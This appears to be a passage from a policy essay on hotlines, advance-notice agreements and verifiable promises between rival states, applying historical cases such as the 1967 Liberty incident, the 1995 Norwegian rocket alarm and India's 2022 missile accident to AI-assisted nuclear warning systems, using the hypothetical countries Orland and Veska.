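The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter, because writing left time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. Orland needed to send almost exactly this message. But the hotline also sped up a message that raised tension two days later, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria.

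In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, learned that Chinese officials thought the United States might be preparing an attack, partly because of American exercises in the South China Sea. He telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that no attack was coming. Nobody has shown that Li believed him, but the call addressed a specific misreading. Milley could make it because he knew what China feared, which he would not have learned from a warning system that only counted Chinese ships and aircraft.

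Channels often fail because one side does not use them. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The side that made the mistake can also fail to communicate. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not admit the error publicly for two days, although the two armies had a hotline. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the missile was unarmed and relations were fairly calm, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. The same hotline helped the two armies arrange a ceasefire in May 2025.

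A message may also be false, like the hoax call that put Pakistan's air force on alert in 2008. Regular tests and encryption make it easier to check who sent a message, but not whether the sender is telling the truth. Checking the sender matters more now that software can imitate a minister's voice.

India later made its claim that the missile launch was accidental more believable by dismissing three air force officers, which a government that had fired deliberately would have been less willing to do. A government that blames software has no officer to dismiss, but it could make its explanation more believable by switching the system off for a month, which would leave it with somewhat less warning of threats.

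### Duties to notify

The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement between Washington and Moscow is the closest model for an AI-incident channel, and unlike the 2026 announcement, it was binding. Each side had to notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects or there were signs of interference with the system, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement therefore covered ambiguous warnings as well as explosions. However, it did not always lead to prompt explanations. Soviet leaders learned of NORAD's November 1979 false alarm from press reports, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the danger.

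Notice before an exercise works differently, because it changes how the other side interprets a movement when it happens. Orland's program tripled its estimated odds of an attack with each ordinary-looking move. If Veska had given notice that fourteen launchers would leave the garrison on Monday, and if peaceful exercises nearly always go as announced, seeing the launchers leave should hardly have changed the estimate.

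Advance notice of a launch has to reach the people or software interpreting the sensors. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the information never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alert went all the way to President Yeltsin. The same failure would occur with software if notices arrived as diplomatic letters and nobody entered them into its data. A simple remedy would be for two governments to agree on a standard form that their systems read automatically. A third party could then deceive both systems at once by forging the form, so each notice would also need confirmation through another channel.

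A state planning an attack can also announce an exercise to disguise its preparations. Russia and Belarus announced that their February 2022 exercise would end on the 20th, then extended it that day. Four days later, Russian troops invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus. Egypt also used exercises to disguise its preparations for war in 1973. Orland should therefore trust a notice only for the movements it describes and only until the end date it gives. An exercise that runs past its announced end is stronger evidence of danger than it would have been without the notice.

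Governments could extend this practice to automated responses. Orland might tell Veska in peacetime that its bombers disperse whenever its warning system reaches a certain level, so that Veska does not mistake the dispersal for a decision by the president. But Veska would then know how to trigger a dispersal whenever it liked, and Orland could use the rule as cover for a real attack. Orland could reduce the second problem by promising that the bombers will leave unarmed, since satellites and other sensors have some chance of detecting weapons being loaded.

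### Which promises can a rival check?

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner addressed this problem in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They add two kinds of cost to the tied hands and sunk costs of earlier signalling theory. A government incurs instalment costs over time, for example through continued verification of AI systems. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them later if it behaves as promised. Investment in interpretable models is a reducible cost, because the models may also be better.

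The table applies their categories to the main proposals.

| Promise | Main kind of cost | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a hotline at any hour | Instalment | Response times in regular tests |
| Give notice of exercises | Instalment, since each notice gives up some surprise | Whether movements match the notice |
| Keep AI out of nuclear warning or launch decisions | Tied hands | Very little of the software |
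| Test AI systems to a shared standard | Sunk or reducible | Results on shared cases, but not which system is in use |
| Explain how people review machine assessments | Tied hands | Procedures in a joint exercise, but not conduct in a crisis |

Most promises that rivals can check concern behaviour in the open. Governments have most often promised human control, which is among the hardest promises to verify. Inspectors can count missiles because they are large and take time to build, but engineers can replace software in minutes, so an inspector who read the code one day would not know what was running the next. Even if an officer does review each warning, the review may be worth little, and observers in Veska could not tell whether the officer spent an hour examining a warning or approved it in four seconds.

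This is a strong objection to treating such a promise as proof, but a public commitment still gives a country's own officers and legislators something to cite when somebody proposes to automate a launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions belong to people.

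Governments could also show control indirectly, by making attacks slow to launch. If Veska stored its warheads away from its missiles, Orland could watch for the lorries that would bring them together. It would not need to know immediately whether a person or a program had ordered the move, because it would have hours to ask. But a slow force is more exposed to a surprise attack, so frightened governments will resist the idea most.

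### Testing and disclosure without helping deceivers

Shared testing standards are the part of this agenda closest to the current US–China talks. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would mainly affect commercial models. A military warning system uses secret data and settings, so a good test result for the public version of the same model would be weak evidence of how the military version performs.

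Rivals could still test whether models on both sides mistake precautions for preparations for attack, without opening their systems to each other. They could agree on a set of historical and invented crises, including false alarms such as the one in 1995, and each run its own models on them. Each government would learn whether its own models make this error, even if it kept the results private. A state could cheat by submitting a model less prone to the error, but it would gain little from hiding the flaw from its own officers.

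Disclosure carries a more serious risk. If Orland announced that its software raises an alarm when two launchers and one intercepted order appear together, Veska would know what to fake and what to conceal. In the earlier example, that kind of knowledge let Veska cut the likelihood ratio of a warning from 18 to 3.

The objection applies mainly to thresholds, sensor coverage and error rates in particular conditions. It is much weaker against disclosing a procedure, such as a rule that no machine warning can start an attack without confirmation from a separate type of sensor and a named officer's approval. Veska could do little with that information except try to fool an extra sensor, and it would know that one false detection was unlikely to bring missiles in return. Veska could not confirm that Orland followed the procedure, but joint exercises would give it some evidence. So would Orland's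 conduct in small incidents, if Orland regularly waited and asked before moving anything.
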